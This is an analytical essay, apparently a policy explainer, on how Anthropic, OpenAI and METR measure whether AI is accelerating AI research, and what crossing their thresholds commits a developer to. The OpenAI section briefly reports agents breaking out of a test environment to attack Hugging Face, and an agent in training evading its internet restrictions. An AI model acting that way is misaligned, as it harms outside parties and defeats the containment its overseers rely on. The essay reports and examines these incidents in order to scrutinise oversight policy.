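A company can also depend heavily on AI without crossing the threshold. Suppose progress would have slowed from 10 points a year to 5 without AI, and AI keeps it at 10. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been, but Anthropic also requires it to be twice the fastest rate previously observed over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Anthropic made this requirement explicit in July, reasoning that whatever was slowing progress might continue to offset the help from AI. This is sensible for a test meant to detect runaway acceleration, but the test can't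 measure how much a company relies on AI. That reliance matters if the AI is untrustworthy, which Anthropic's policy treats as a separate risk.

### Anthropic's readings in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, critics cited the figure as a sign that Anthropic was racing ahead. But Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report from the same month, found no sustained twofold acceleration.

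Both can be true, because the share of work that Claude leads is different from the speed of the whole. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people took as long as before over the rest, all the work would take 74% of the original time, a speedup of

1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35

If Claude also helped people do the other 74% one and a half times as fast, the speedup would be 1.5/0.74, or just over 2. The 26% figure is therefore consistent with either answer. Anthropic notes in its policy that even doubling the speed of the work need not double the rate of progress. Researchers may also still have to wait for training runs to finish.

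Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece of work. Independent people could check those ratings by rating a random sample themselves. With a sample of 400 tasks, the margin of error on a share of 26% would be about 4 percentage points, small enough to reveal a serious bias.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the twofold threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

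In November METR published a broader assessment. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI's own work probably explained most of the acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one.) The uncertainty ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier speed, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no practical meaning.

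Anthropic changed its answer a few days later. On 10 November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, it told the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had said that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements don't conflict, because the card assesses one model and the filing assesses the company's research as a whole.

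Using expectations has a clear advantage because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is complete. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and METR could not publish some of the forecasts because Anthropic had redacted them. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't specify which future models it has in mind or how much faster it expects progress to become.

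OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, by contrast, attributed his company's acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Under Anthropic's test, this explanation could keep OpenAI below the threshold even if its progress had doubled. The two companies may really differ, but nobody has compared them using the same method.

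### When models outgrow the measurement

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, reports METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes nearly all the longest tasks, testers can tell that its horizon is long, but not whether it is 20 hours or 200.

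The forum post on OpenAI's red line proposes that developers halt when the horizon reaches two months, as measured by an independent body. Two months is about 340 working hours, more than 20 times the highest value that METR considers reliable. The proposal would take the decision away from OpenAI, but the independent body would first need a test with much longer tasks. A test of 30 two-month tasks, each completed by three people for comparison, would require 15 years of skilled work. Many people could share that work, but the test might be out of date by the time they finished.

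With a capability index, developers don't have to set month-long tasks, but they have trouble detecting a change in the speed of progress quickly. Suppose models normally gain 10 points a year and have just gained 10 in six months. If the measured gain could be wrong by 3 points either way, the true rate is between 14 and 26 points a year, or 1.4 to 2.6 times normal. Waiting another six months would narrow the range, but a developer that really had doubled its speed would make another year's worth of normal progress in that time.

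### What a crossing commits a developer to

Anthropic's policy previously committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite dropped this as a unilateral commitment. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research.

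Anthropic's current policy still commits it to delay in two situations. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither commitment covers the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which a close competitor lacks strong safety measures. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

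The threshold also affects outside review. Anthropic must have an external reviewer examine any risk report that covers a highly capable model and redacts important information. Under the policy, a model is highly capable if "it crosses the threshold for automated AI R&D". Anthropic says its overall research has crossed the threshold but Mythos 5.2 has not. On a literal reading, the company may therefore have met the threshold without having any model that triggers the review. This is probably a drafting oversight, because the policy elsewhere treats the threshold and the definition as equivalent. Zinner reports that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of its finding. About a week later, the Financial Times reported that the company had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

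GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* supports the rewrite with reservations. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, but notes that the new reports rely largely on the company's own account and warns that competitors may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical sounds firmer. An incident in July 2026 tested it in cybersecurity, which has its own Critical level. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Only OpenAI had the authority to decide whether this showed a Critical capability, and Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) reported disagreement over the question. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if it didn't, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Others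 thought the definition might require a more severe kind of software flaw.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the attack and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later with stronger safeguards, and OpenAI itself judged when those safeguards were good enough.

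Later in September, an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and it shelved the release of Astra's successor. None of these pauses resulted from the self-improvement threshold. They show that a leading developer will sometimes stop training to its own disadvantage, but they followed visible security failures. Research could accelerate without causing any failure that people notice.

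### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new requirements, including safety cases (also called assurance cases) and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. The company has also called on all developers to agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

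A safety case is harder to write for training than for a finished product because the model changes throughout the run, so each test result soon goes out of date. OpenAI is less certain how a model will behave during training, so it relies more on containment and monitoring then. It now does this training without live internet access and uses its strongest models to attack the barriers and find weaknesses.

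The barriers can stay the same while the model changes, so evidence about them stays valid longer than evidence about the model. But the attacking models may be weaker than the one in training. If the new model is better at finding security flaws, the test will have underestimated the attacks the barriers have to withstand. The case would need to limit how much more capable the model may become before staff repeat the attack.

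### A speed limit that needs no measurement

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the rule and finds it hopelessly weak. If dangerous models were six generations away, as he supposes for the sake of argument, the rule would delay them by at most 84 days.

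Amodei wants a law with a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. If a company finished a new model every 90 days, a 14-day rule would leave 76 days in which each model could help build the next, while a 90-day rule would leave none. Older models could still help during the wait.

The company can follow such a rule without measuring acceleration or identifying its cause. But it has to separate capability research, which the rule covers, from safety and security work, which the rule exempts. Better software for finding errors in training runs could serve either purpose. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic draws this line for itself, and that nobody outside the company could check whether it keeps to the 14 days. The blog makes the same complaint about Anthropic's postponement of its next model's initial training from November to January,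 since only Anthropic knew the original date.

### Flexible thresholds and outside control

Developers have some good reasons for keeping their thresholds flexible. In 2024, Anthropic replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, because tests chosen in advance might miss new dangers or be too strict. It also stopped making comprehensive assessments every three months after finding that teams were prioritizing frequent tests over better ones. The company admits that its research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A law that had adopted the 2024 definition might now measure the wrong thing.

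The weakness of this argument is that the company revising the threshold also benefits from revisions that make it harder to reach. Anthropic's change in July excluded some cases of heavy AI assistance, and four months later the company decided that it had crossed the threshold anyway. This suggests that the change wasn't a way of avoiding the threshold, but outsiders had little means of knowing that in July.

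Pachocki's proposal would give different companies a common measurement. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) explains that he wants shared limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For *N* pieces of text, where the model gave the correct next piece a probability *p*ᵢ, the logarithm of perplexity is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

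On OpenAI's internal code, *L* was about 0.91 for GPT-4, which means the model typically assigned the correct next piece a probability of about 40%. OpenAI expects important new abilities to appear when *L* is between 0.70 and 0.68, a probability of about 50%. Developers would stop at an agreed value of *L* until they could monitor AI behaviour better.

Perplexity is much easier to measure than performance on a month-long task, but Pachocki acknowledges several problems. Companies use different test data, and a model that reasons at length before answering becomes more capable without any change in perplexity. The limit would also not cover an agent's gains from new memories or tools, since its underlying model predicts text exactly as before. He would therefore combine perplexity with other measurements.

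Outside audits could work even while the definitions are changing. METR's figure of 1.97 is the best evidence for such audits, because METR could calculate it only with information the public could not see. Amodei's proposed law would go further. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that government agencies or licensed organisations would test new models, evaluators inside the companies would have access similar to that of employees, and regulators could block training or internal use if they found the risks unacceptable. Anthropic's policy already says that third parties would probably be the best judges of whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate.

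In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) considers domestic rules insufficient. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so the United States would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. An agreement that limited the speed of research in both countries would need inspectors who could tell how much of a company's progress came from AI. METR had difficulty determining this at a single, cooperating company.
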